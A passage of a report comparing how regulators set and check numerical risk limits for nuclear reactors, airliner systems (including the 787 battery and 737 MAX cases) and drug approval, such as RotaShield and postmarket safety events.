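The worldwide accident rate is about five times NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Applying Raju's method to the benchmark gives a probability of only about 3 in 100,000 that the true world average was that low, or 1 in 1,000 if Fukushima is counted as one accident. But NRC set the benchmark for American plants, and seven of the eight accidents happened elsewhere. American plants had one accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. From this, Siu and colleagues estimated that the true American rate was probably between 1 in 100,000 and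 8 in 10,000. The benchmark is well inside that range, so the American record doesn't show whether American plants met it.

The calculated frequencies for operating American plants also fit their record reasonably well. Siu and colleagues found recent estimates for 61 reactors, ranging from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At the average of 5 in 100,000, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is roughly one in six, so an accident would be somewhat unlucky but not strange. Operators also made many improvements between Three Mile Island and these estimates, so the true rate for most of those years may have been higher.

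The fivefold gap depends on which accidents one counts. Several estimates of the world rate made after Fukushima ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000. In 2011 Thomas Cochran counted eleven accidents, but in a later version he counted six. Kaiser counted three, treating Fukushima as a single accident, and estimated a rate of 2 in 10,000. The 95% range for that estimate was about 0.4 to 6 in 10,000, which includes the NRC's benchmark.

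The other gap remains large under any reasonable choice of which accidents to count. The observed rate is about 700 times Areva's figure, 1,000 times Westinghouse's and 5,000 times the one for Kudankulam. Either the new designs are hundreds or thousands of times safer than earlier reactors, or the calculations leave out most of the risk. Both may be partly true. Designers have learned from earlier accidents and assessments, and the AP1000 is a very different design from the Chernobyl reactor. But the only evidence that new reactors are as much as a thousand times safer comes from the same kind of calculation.

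### What world averages can say about one plant

George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, started the project behind the 2016 report in response to critics who compared calculated accident frequencies with the worldwide record. According to the foreword, he was concerned that this comparison was oversimplified.

The report's main objection is that an average of this sort treats reactors as "exchangeable", as though all had the same design and ran under the same conditions. Even among American boiling-water reactors, calculated core damage frequencies differ by a factor of about 20. Plants differ in how many emergency generators they have, where those generators stand, and which floods and earthquakes they face. Plants also change as operators improve them after accidents or in response to risk assessments. An average over decades and countries may therefore not describe any plant now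 in operation.

The accident record is also of little use for most of NRC's decisions. Suppose an operator asks to keep a backup pump out of service for longer during repairs. The world accident rate is the same whatever NRC decides, but a probabilistic risk assessment can estimate how much the change would add to the plant's risk. NRC treats an increase of up to 1 in a million per reactor-year as small. Many of the assessment's errors affect the estimates both with and without the change, so the difference is more reliable than either total.

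Risk assessments have also revealed dangers before an accident did. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 found that a break in a small pipe could add more to overall risk than the large break that designers had concentrated on. Later assessments drew attention to the danger of a plant losing all alternating-current power, and in 1988 the NRC began to require plants to withstand such a loss for a set period.

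These are good reasons to keep calculating, but they do not show that the totals are right. Siu and colleagues also argue that a risk assessment does not predict the future, so an accident that follows a route the analysts thought unlikely does not necessarily prove them wrong. That is fair, but if no single accident can count against the total, the only outside check is the accumulated record of many plants. The report partly accepts this, calling the world estimates "not entirely devoid of value" because a large gap can prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

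Critics of the calculations also need to be careful with definitions. Raju counted five large releases of radioactive material: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima. But the British definition of a large release starts at 10,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. Three Mile Island released about 0.55 terabecquerels, and Chernobyl about 1.2 million. Siu and colleagues counted only Chernobyl as both large and early, because the evacuation at Fukushima began hours before the first release. One such release in about 15,200 reactor-years gives a rate of 7 in 100,000 per reactor-year, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 20 in 100,000. The NRC's guideline of 1 in 100,000 lies within that range.

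### Why calculated frequencies can be far too low

Fukushima Daiichi had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju used them to show how a calculation can go wrong. Suppose that each generator has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, which is pessimistic, and that they fail independently. The probability that exactly 12 of the 13 fail is then

13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9 ≈ 1 in 100 billion per year.

In March 2011 the tsunami disabled 12 of the generators at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If a wave high enough to flood the generators arrives once in 1,000 years (an invented figure), they will all fail together about that often, however many there are. Adding generators reduces the risk from independent failures, but reducing the risk from the wave requires a different arrangement, such as putting some of them on higher ground.

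Even a small share of failures with a common cause can account for most of the risk of catastrophe. In 1966 General Electric calculated that its reactors had a one in a million chance per year of a catastrophic failure by multiplying the failure rates of three major subsystems, each expected to fail only once in 100 years (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If one in every hundred of those subsystem failures had a cause that disabled all three, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the company's figure.

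Modern assessments are much better than this. They include common-cause failures, and the fuller ones cover fires, floods and earthquakes. But the lower the calculated frequency, the more it depends on having a complete list of accident sequences. As designers reduce the risk from the known sequences, the ones nobody has thought of make up a growing share of the remaining risk. To claim a total of 1 in ten million per year, an analyst has to be confident that no overlooked flood, earthquake, human mistake or other event would damage the core more often than that. Records of floods and earthquakes cover only a tiny fraction of ten million years.

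Siu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that the methods for some external hazards, such as tsunamis, are less mature than those for failures inside the plant. The published uncertainty ranges usually cover uncertainty about a model's inputs, such as the failure rate of a pump, but not about the model itself or the accident sequences it leaves out. A full assessment typically gives a range that spans a factor of ten or more, and the real uncertainty is larger.

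### Low estimates in Japan

After Fukushima, Japan's regulator required operators to carry out and publish a risk assessment every five years. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for eleven Japanese reactors with those for American reactors of the same generation and broadly similar design. It covers only accidents that start inside the plant during normal operation, so that differences in earthquake or tsunami risk don't affect the comparison, and it leaves out internal flooding where possible. The estimated accident frequencies for the Japanese reactors averaged 2.5 in a million per reactor-year, about a tenth of the American figure. Some of these older Japanese plants had estimates as low as those for new American designs.

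Narukawa and colleagues looked for an explanation in the published documents. Japanese plants had added emergency equipment after 2011, but an earlier assessment found that one of the main additions, a separate backup facility for severe accidents, only halved the calculated frequency. Some Japanese plants switch automatically to a second source of cooling water, which removes a chance for operator error, but so do some American ones. Japanese analysts also used lower failure rates for several important components, including diesel generators and pumps, some of them about a tenth of the American rates. The researchers did not rerun the models with American failure rates, so they could not say how much of the gap this explained. They concluded that no single factor was enough to explain the gap and that the low figures should not be read as a direct measure of safety.

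The history of the Japanese estimates supports that conclusion. For many of the plants, the recent figures are higher than those from 2004, even though the plants have since added a good deal of safety equipment. In the United States, calculated frequencies have generally fallen over time. The most likely explanation is that the earlier Japanese assessments were too optimistic.

This matters for any limit a regulator sets on calculated risk. If Japan and the United States both adopted a limit of 1 in 100,000, a plant that failed under American assumptions might pass under Japanese ones with no change to its equipment. Narukawa and colleagues warn that a low estimate can also become a reason to leave a plant as it is.

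### Deaths, land and evacuation

The NRC's numerical objectives count only deaths, so even a perfect calculation would leave out much of what people lost at Chernobyl and Fukushima. It would not include abandoned towns, lost farmland or the harm that evacuation can cause. Siu and colleagues report that Chernobyl caused no early deaths from radiation among people living off the site, although the evacuation did not begin for about ten hours. Some estimates put the economic damage from Fukushima as high as $200 billion.

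The objectives can even make an accident look milder when people lose more land. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) attributes a large part of the radiation dose from a severe accident to contaminated ground and food rather than to the passing cloud. If the authorities move people away and forbid farming, the dose and the calculated number of cancers fall, but the result leaves out the losses of the people who moved.

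A limit on deaths alone can also permit quite frequent accidents. In 1996 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told NRC that the health objectives by themselves might allow a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year. For a hundred reactors, that would average more than one damaged core every ten years. The committee therefore wanted NRC to make its benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a fundamental goal.

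The committee's advice led NRC to reconsider the whole policy. In *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Callan (1998), who headed NRC's staff, set out the options for the commissioners. Callan wrote that land contamination could be a "major societal impact" of an accident, and one arguably unique to nuclear power among current ways of generating electricity. A goal for it would make clear that it mattered, but might seem to shift attention away from public health and would take the staff a good deal of time to develop. Callan also pointed out that the commissioners had adopted the 1986 policy with Chernobyl fresh in their minds and had still left land contamination out.

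The cancer objective ignores how many people live near a plant. When NRC weighed the costs and benefits of a new requirement, it did add up the doses to everyone within fifty miles and consider contaminated land, but it had not stated a level at which these losses to society as a whole became unacceptable.

Few people pressed for a change. At a public workshop in November 1999, industry representatives said that the existing policy worked well and that a core damage goal would in effect be a new and stricter standard. A representative of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules. Travers, who had succeeded Callan, recommended against a new goal for land or for overall harm to society. He proposed adding a statement that there should be no adverse impact on the environment, and making the prevention of severe core damage a qualitative goal.

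The commissioners rejected both additions in June 2000 (Vietti-Cook, 2000, *Staff Requirements*). They agreed to say only that NRC would consider the need to minimise environmental harm. The following January, Travers (2001) submitted a text with this weaker wording in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. It also stated more firmly that the safety goals were "goals" and not limits. In March the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, wrote to the chairman of NRC to object to what it called major new additions in this version.

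In April 2001 the commissioners voted 4 to 1 against issuing the new statement, with only Commissioner Dicus in favour (Vietti-Cook, 2001, *Commission Voting Record*). They asked the staff to return with "a more significant revision" once other work on risk had made progress (Vietti-Cook, 2001, *Staff Requirements*). The 1986 objectives were still unchanged ten years later, when the Fukushima accident forced whole towns to evacuate.

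### Part 53 and the choice of metric

NRC has since moved further from a single set of numbers for new kinds of reactor. After the commissioners refused to make the health objectives binding, the final rule of March 2026, known as Part 53, let applicants propose their own risk metrics. NRC received 152 submissions on the proposed rule, containing 915 comments, and two people sent more than a third of the submissions (NRC, 2026).

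This flexibility has practical advantages. NRC's definition of core damage describes a core that loses its cooling water and overheats, which makes little sense for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. A designer may also be able to show that a small reactor is safe without calculating cancer rates for miles around. But the flexibility also makes plants harder to compare, and the Japanese figures show that results can differ tenfold even when everyone uses the same metric. An applicant may also prefer a metric on which its design does well. NRC then has to judge both the metric and the estimate for a reactor that has not yet operated.

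## Aircraft: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators had far more data than nuclear regulators, who have only a handful of past accidents to compare a new reactor with. By the 1960s airliners had flown enough hours to show how often they crashed, and British regulators used that record to set an acceptable level of risk for the supersonic Concorde, which had no record of its own. Their reasoning produced the limit that still applies to the systems on large airliners.

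### From the accident rate to the limit

FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes a short history of the number. The British regulators took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, such as the controls and the electrical supply. Concorde's systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours:

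0.1 × 1 in 1 million = 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

This limit covered all the systems together, so a maker would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results. The regulators found that impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the total:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour.

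Britain wrote this figure into its general airworthiness requirements, and the FAA adopted it in its 1982 guidance. The American regulation itself requires only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable".

The accident rate came from experience, but the 10% was a rough estimate and the hundred was little more than a convenient round number. According to European guidance, reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024), regulators assumed the hundred "arbitrarily". If an airliner had 300 such failures, all exactly at the limit, their combined risk would be three times what the regulators intended. The FAA also accepts a calculated figure of up to 3 in a billion as "on the order of" 1 in a billion.

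The level is essentially a comparative standard, under which the systems on a new aircraft should be no more dangerous than those on the airliners people already flew in. The FAA's history contains no separate argument that passengers found one severe accident per million hours acceptable. The existing accident rate served as the evidence of what was acceptable, as in Chauncey Starr's work on revealed preferences.

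One in a billion is also less strict than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one model each fly 60,000 hours (both figures are invented), for a total of 60 million hours. A type of failure exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance of ever happening in that fleet. This fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable", a failure not expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one model. But a hundred different types of failure, all at the limit, would cause six catastrophic accidents on average. The fleet's safety therefore depends on most of them being much rarer than the limit allows.

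### How a maker shows compliance

Testing this limit would take three billion failure-free hours, fifty times as many as that imaginary fleet would fly in its lifetime, so makers have to rely on analysis. They list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and classify each failure by its effects.

| Class | Effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
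| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter. A manufacturer that classifies a failure one step too low therefore works to a limit that is 100 times too lax, however good its later calculations are.

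For the more serious classes, engineers work in both directions. They start from each component and ask what would happen if it failed, and they work back from each dangerous outcome with a fault tree, as reactor analysts do. Redundancy does most of the work of reaching very low numbers. Suppose that a function has a main unit and a backup, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If both work at the start of a one-hour flight and fail independently, the chance of losing both during the flight is

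1 in 100,000 × 1 in 100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

which is ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic failure.

Now suppose the backup can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. On average, it will already be broken on 1 flight in 200, and the chance of losing both units rises to 1 in 20 million per hour, fifty times the limit. To meet the limit, mechanics would have to check the backup every 20 hours. The FAA calls such an undetected fault a latent failure. Airlines must carry out some checks because calculations like this one depend on them.

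Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its estimated probability. The FAA counts a group of failures as one if the maker cannot show they are independent, so the rule also covers common-cause failures. Makers have to check for equipment placed too close together, outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and errors in design or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part. There are narrow exceptions, for example where a supposed failure is so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen.

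FAA does not rely on the numbers alone. A maker can calculate a probability below one in a billion and still fail to comply if experience shows that the failure can occur. FAA also says that the figures are not targets for the accident rate. It does not apply them to evacuation equipment, because emergencies vary too much for anyone to calculate a meaningful probability. For complex electronics and software, it relies partly on checks of how the maker developed and tested the system, because the methods that suit simpler equipment can miss design errors.

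### The Boeing 787 battery

In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787, both as the main battery and to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. The 787 would be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable batteries of this type. The FAA knew that makers of phones and electric cars had had safety problems with lithium-ion batteries, which were more prone than older types to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure.

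FAA's existing rules did not cover these dangers, so in 2007 it issued nine special conditions for the 787. Among other things, the design had to rule out thermal runaway, keep harmful gases from building up in the aircraft and control charging automatically. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014), FAA had set the same conditions the year before for the Airbus A380's emergency-light batteries, which differed from the 787's batteries in capacity and layout.

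Boeing supplied most of the numbers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described Boeing's safety assessment in its report on the first battery failure. Boeing classed a battery releasing smoke and fire as catastrophic, with a limit of 1 in a billion flight hours, and one releasing smoke without fire as hazardous, with a limit of 1 in 10 million. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and added protection against overcharging. It expected other faults, including a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells, to make the cell vent smoke, which the aircraft's ventilation could handle.

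To estimate how often a cell would vent, the Japanese battery maker GS Yuasa used the record of about 14,000 similar cells that it had made for industry. None had failed. GS Yuasa put zero failures into a Poisson calculation and used a confidence level of 60%. With no failures in T hours, the 60% upper bound on the failure rate λ comes from

e^(−λT) = 0.4, so λ ≈ 0.92/T.

The rule of three, which uses 95% confidence, would have given a figure about three times higher. Boeing used GS Yuasa's data to estimate one venting in about 10 million flight hours.

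On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, and a mechanic saw flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit. The aircraft had flown for only 169 hours. Nine days later the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 climbing over Japan. The crew made an emergency landing, and four passengers suffered minor injuries while leaving by the slides. The whole 787 fleet had by then flown less than 52,000 hours:

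2 events in 52,000 hours = 1 in 26,000 hours

10,000,000 ÷ 26,000 ≈ 385

Venting was therefore at least 385 times as frequent as Boeing had estimated. If the estimate was for each battery rather than each aircraft, the ratio is about half that, since a 787 carries two. A third battery vented in January 2014, making three events in under 250,000 hours, which is still at least 120 times the estimated rate. Bad luck is a poor explanation, even with so few events, because the chance of two or more ventings in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000 if Boeing's rate had been correct.

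The Boston battery also caught fire. Boeing had classed a battery fire as catastrophic, and it was supposed to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. This fire happened on the ground after the passengers had left, and the only injury was a firefighter's minor burn.

The choice of confidence level explains a factor of about three, so something else must explain the rest. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's method was normal practice for parts made by the same process and used under similar stress. But it found no documented comparison between the cells' use in industry and in an aircraft, where they face altitude changes and different electrical loads. The absence of failures among 14,000 cells was therefore good evidence about industrial use but much weaker evidence about the 787.

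Boeing also wrongly assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others. It relied mainly on a single test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a prototype battery. The cell vented smoke, and its neighbours grew warmer but did not vent. However, GS Yuasa had not connected the battery case to an electrical ground, as it would be in the aircraft, or run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature. When Japanese investigators repeated the test after the incidents, the failure spread through the battery only when the ground wire was attached. They concluded that in flight the first cell had probably swollen until it touched a metal bar, which sent a large current through the battery case and caused arcing that helped the failure to spread. American tests found that the failure could also spread without a ground wire if the battery was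 hot enough.

Boeing's safety assessment did not state this assumption explicitly or justify it. Reviewers at Boeing and the FAA did not notice that the worst case was missing, and the FAA did not require a test of thermal runaway. The draft FAA guidance Boeing was using advised manufacturers to add a safety margin to the analysis or the design when they could not fully justify a critical assumption.

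The FAA grounded the American 787s after the second event and let them fly again in April 2013 with a modified battery. Boeing added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside. Investigators never conclusively established what caused the short circuits, so Boeing could not be sure of preventing another one. The enclosure made the aircraft's safety depend less on how often cells failed. When a cell vented at Tokyo's Narita airport in 2014, the other seven kept working and the enclosure kept the leaking fluid out of the cabin.

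### The 737 MAX and its pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX had a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft explains that MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. On 10 March 2019 the same sequence brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight about six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

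Both crashes began with a single faulty sensor. The rules don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, so a design that relied on one sensor could comply only if the safety assessment put its failure in a less severe class. The class depends partly on how pilots are expected to respond. A false activation of MCAS would mean extra work for the crew and a smaller safety margin if the pilots quickly recognised and corrected it, but it could lead to the loss of the aircraft if they didn't. An assumption about the pilots' response could therefore change both the permitted probability of the failure and whether the aircraft needed a second sensor to check the first.

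NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined this part of the certification. When it published the report, NTSB explained that the pilots in the two accidents did not respond as Boeing's hazard assessments had assumed. FAA's guidance allowed such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how to account for several alerts going off at once. Robert Sumwalt, then NTSB's chairman, also said that the crews had faced multiple alarms and that the certification had not anticipated how they would react, the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

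Pilots could overcome the fault. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS had activated wrongly on the same aircraft, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electrical power to the system that moves the tail. They flew on safely to Jakarta, but the captain did not record the use of the cut-out switches for the next crew. The assumption also had to hold for two pilots without a third to help them. Some people blamed the two airlines' training and maintenance. The House committee reported problems with both, but also noted that the captains of the two flights that crashed had each flown more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

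In this case, a better estimate of how often the sensor failed would have made little difference. Boeing had already misjudged how serious the failure would be, and a fault tree cannot correct that error.

### The 2024 rule

The FAA revised its requirements in August 2024 with a final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which gives manufacturers common criteria for assessing systems on large aircraft, including flight controls and engines. The agency intended the rule to reduce the risks behind past accidents and the risks of new flight-control technology. According to Aviation Week's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024), the rule addresses four NTSB recommendations from three accident investigations.

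The rule adds a "hazardous" class, which European regulators had used for decades, to the American scheme and sets specific requirements for latent failures. The FAA's new guidance also implements a 2020 instruction from Congress, given after the MAX crashes, to make manufacturers document certain failures and how long pilots take to respond to them. A manufacturer may count on the crew to deal with a failure only if that assumption fits service experience and studies of human performance, and the response does not require exceptional skill or strength.

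Much of this predated 2024. An advisory committee had recommended changes to the rule and its guidance in 2002, and Boeing had used the draft guidance for the 787. The FAA had therefore advised manufacturers to justify their assumptions before the battery assessment went wrong. The new rule strengthens these duties, but its success still depends on whether reviewers notice assumptions that nobody has written down.

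FAA left the figure of one in a billion unchanged.

### How much credit the number deserves

Flying became much safer over the decades in which regulators used this limit. The House committee called it extraordinary that two new aircraft of the same model crashed within five months, given how much aviation safety had improved in the previous twenty years. The FAA says it has kept the values because the resulting safety has proved acceptable in service.

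The target can explain only part of the fall in accidents. If the British estimate was right, systems caused about a tenth of severe accidents in the 1960s, so even systems that never failed would have cut the total by only that much. Better systems can also prevent accidents with other causes, for example by warning a crew that they are flying towards a mountain, but that depends on what the system does as well as on how rarely it fails.

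When FAA adopted the numbers, it mainly wanted to keep the chance of a catastrophic accident from rising as designers added more systems on which safety depended. The long service record suggests that it succeeded. But aircraft makers applied the numerical limit together with redundancy, the ban on catastrophic single failures, regular inspections and engineering judgement, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much each contributed. The ban on single failures may well have mattered more than the numerical limit, because a maker cannot satisfy it by assuming an optimistic failure rate.

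A level based on experience can also go out of date. If severe accidents are now ten times rarer than in the 1960s and systems still cause a tenth of them, the original calculation would give a limit of one catastrophic failure in 10 billion flight hours. The FAA still starts from the safety of 1960s airliners, although passengers today may reasonably expect flights to be safer.

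## Drug approval: benefit against risk, judged from trials

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medicine that kills some of the people who take it if the medicine does enough good for the others. American drug law sets no numerical limit on that risk like aviation's one in a billion. A drug company has to test its product on people before selling it, whereas an aircraft maker has to calculate how rarely a system will fail. Congress set the standard for approval long before most of today's drugs existed, but the FDA always has some direct experience of a drug when it applies that standard.

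### The 1962 standard

From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress changed the law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Although the disaster was about safety, the main change was to require evidence that a drug worked. Regulators need that evidence to judge risk too, because they can't say whether a risk is worth taking without knowing how much the drug helps the patient.

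The law now requires "substantial evidence" that a drug does what its maker claims. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, quotes the law's definition of such evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, so researchers can separate its effect from natural recovery or the patients' expectations.

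Under the customary statistical test for benefit, a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance, or 1 in 40, of passing a trial by luck. The FDA has traditionally wanted two such trials, and a drug with no effect has at most a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both.

There is no such number for harm. The FDA must also find the drug safe, but because all drugs have adverse effects, it takes "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks when the drug is used as labeled. A drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. The permitted level of harm therefore varies with the disease. For example, doctors give cancer patients drugs whose risks would be unacceptable in a treatment for hay fever.

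Weighing a drug's benefits against its risks lets the FDA consider what patients stand to lose without treatment, which a single limit on risk could not do. But it makes compliance hard for outsiders to check, because two competent reviewers can agree on every figure in an application and still disagree about whether the benefit is worth the risk.

### Trials before sale

Companies test a drug in phases, and some people have proposed deploying AI in stages the same way. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients and gives a first indication of whether the drug works. Phase 3 trials, with several hundred to a few thousand patients, supply most of the evidence for approval. A bad result in any phase can end the programme while few people have taken the drug.

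Trials still involve few patients compared with the number who later use the drug. The medical news site MDedge reported that most of the trials that decide an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If 500 of those patients take the drug and none suffers a particular harm, the rule of three implies that the rate of that harm could still be as high as 1 in 167.

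Regulators set a rough minimum for how many people should take a drug before approval, and for how long. International guidance from 1995, which the FDA still recommends to companies, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. It suggests that about 1,500 people take such a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 who take it for six months and 100 who take it for a year. If none of those 100 people suffers a given harm, its rate over a year could still be as high as 3%. The guidance sets out how much evidence regulators should have about a drug's risks, without setting a maximum acceptable risk.

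### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The first licensed vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield, prevented roughly 70 to 90% of severe cases in trials. The FDA approved the vaccine on 31 August 1998, and official advisers recommended it for all American infants.

Of about 10,000 infants who received the vaccine in trials, five developed intussusception, in which one section of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. It is the most common cause of bowel obstruction in infants and can be fatal if untreated. It also occurs in unvaccinated infants, and one of about 4,600 who received a placebo developed it. The rate was higher in the vaccinated group, but with so few cases the difference could easily have been due to chance.

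The trials were not designed to measure the risk of intussusception, but neither the company nor the authorities ignored the cases. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a review of the evidence, the package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect, and a search term for it was added to the national system for reporting vaccine side effects. By 7 July 1999 that system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, and the authorities suspended use of the vaccine. Investigators then compared affected infants with healthy ones and found that the odds of intussusception were about 37 times higher three to seven days after the first dose (*Intussusception following rotavirus vaccination*). Wyeth withdrew the vaccine on 15 October 1999, by which time there were 101 confirmed cases. These dates and counts are from *The dichotomy of pathogens and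 allergens in vaccination approaches*.

*Rotavirus Vaccines*, a history of the field, puts the final estimate at one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused only one or two cases in the trials. No analysis of the trial data could have settled the question, because even if none of the 10,000 infants had developed the condition, the upper bound would have been 3 in 10,000, higher than the rate investigators later found.

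Regulators wanted much larger trials for the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix. Each trial enrolled more than 60,000 infants and vaccinated about half of them. The trials had to be this large because if 30,000 infants were vaccinated and none had a case, the upper bound on the risk would be 1 in 10,000, about the risk from RotaShield. In practice, some cases would have occurred anyway, so the researchers had to compare the vaccinated infants with the placebo group. The trials excluded a risk as high as RotaShield's, according to *Childhood Intussusception*, but after the vaccines came into wide use, researchers in some countries found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* gives a range of about one to six per 100,000 across five countries. Excluding a risk of 1 in 100,000 beforehand would have required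 300,000 vaccinated infants. Regulators kept both vaccines in use because the vaccines prevent far more serious illness than they cause.

Withdrawing RotaShield was less clearly right for the whole world. Before vaccination, rotavirus killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, mostly in poor countries. With about 130 million births a year, that is one death per 220 to 370 births. In the United States it killed a few dozen children a year out of about four million births, or about 1 in 100,000. A vaccine that caused one bowel obstruction per 10,000 infants was hard to defend there because few infants would have died of rotavirus, although most of those with obstructions could have surgery. In countries with many rotavirus deaths, the benefit could have been much greater than the harm, even with poorer access to surgery. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu,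 Nigeria* notes that the withdrawal delayed efforts against rotavirus worldwide, and the next vaccine reached the American market only in 2006.

India later approved its own vaccine, ROTAVAC, from trials that were again too small to measure the risk of intussusception. Researchers therefore monitored for it in three states as the public health system introduced the vaccine. They found no increase in risk in the 21 days after any dose.

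### What the FDA learned after approval

RotaShield was unusual in that it left the market. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, identified all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. The safety events they counted were withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on American drug labels) and public safety communications from the FDA.

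There were 123 such events, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%). Only three were withdrawals, while 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, so millions of people could have taken a popular drug before its label described the danger.

Events were 3.8 times as frequent for psychiatric drugs as for the comparison group, and about twice as frequent for biological products, such as antibodies, and for drugs that the FDA approved early on limited evidence. They were also nearly twice as frequent when the FDA decided close to its deadline. Reviewers may have hurried, or difficult applications may both take longer to review and lead to more events. Speed alone was not the problem, because drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer events.

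The 32% figure shows how often the FDA approved a new drug without knowing about a serious risk. These approvals were not necessarily wrong. In most cases doctors received a new warning and went on prescribing the drug, which suggests that the benefit still outweighed the risk, at least for some patients.

Newer counts look higher, partly because they include milder events. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated FDA approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary "warnings and precautions" on the label, which Downing and colleagues had not counted. Six drugs received a new boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons.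 *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found safety changes to the labels of 69% of drugs for rare diseases approved from 1999 to 2018, but serious events for only 14.5%.

These counts also depend on how closely each drug is studied, so the lack of a recorded safety event doesn't show that a drug is safe. Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of 13 drugs when the FDA had required a safety analysis in the follow-up study, and for 24 of 39 when it had not. The FDA may have required the analysis for drugs it was already worried about, but some of the difference probably comes from better detection.

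*US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counts 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 of them, typically for severe safety concerns such as damage to the liver, heart or blood, and manufacturers discontinued the other 88.

### The cost of waiting

Monitoring after sale mainly corrects mistaken approvals. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, patients fall ill and their doctors may report it. But nobody can identify the patients who die because the agency rejected or delayed a good drug.

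In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the American economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had done more harm than good for this reason. The number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half. Peltzman used the pattern before 1962 to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and counted the missing ones as a loss to patients. He then looked for an offsetting gain. If many of the older drugs had been useless, their sales should have fallen as doctors discovered this, but he found little sign of such a fall.

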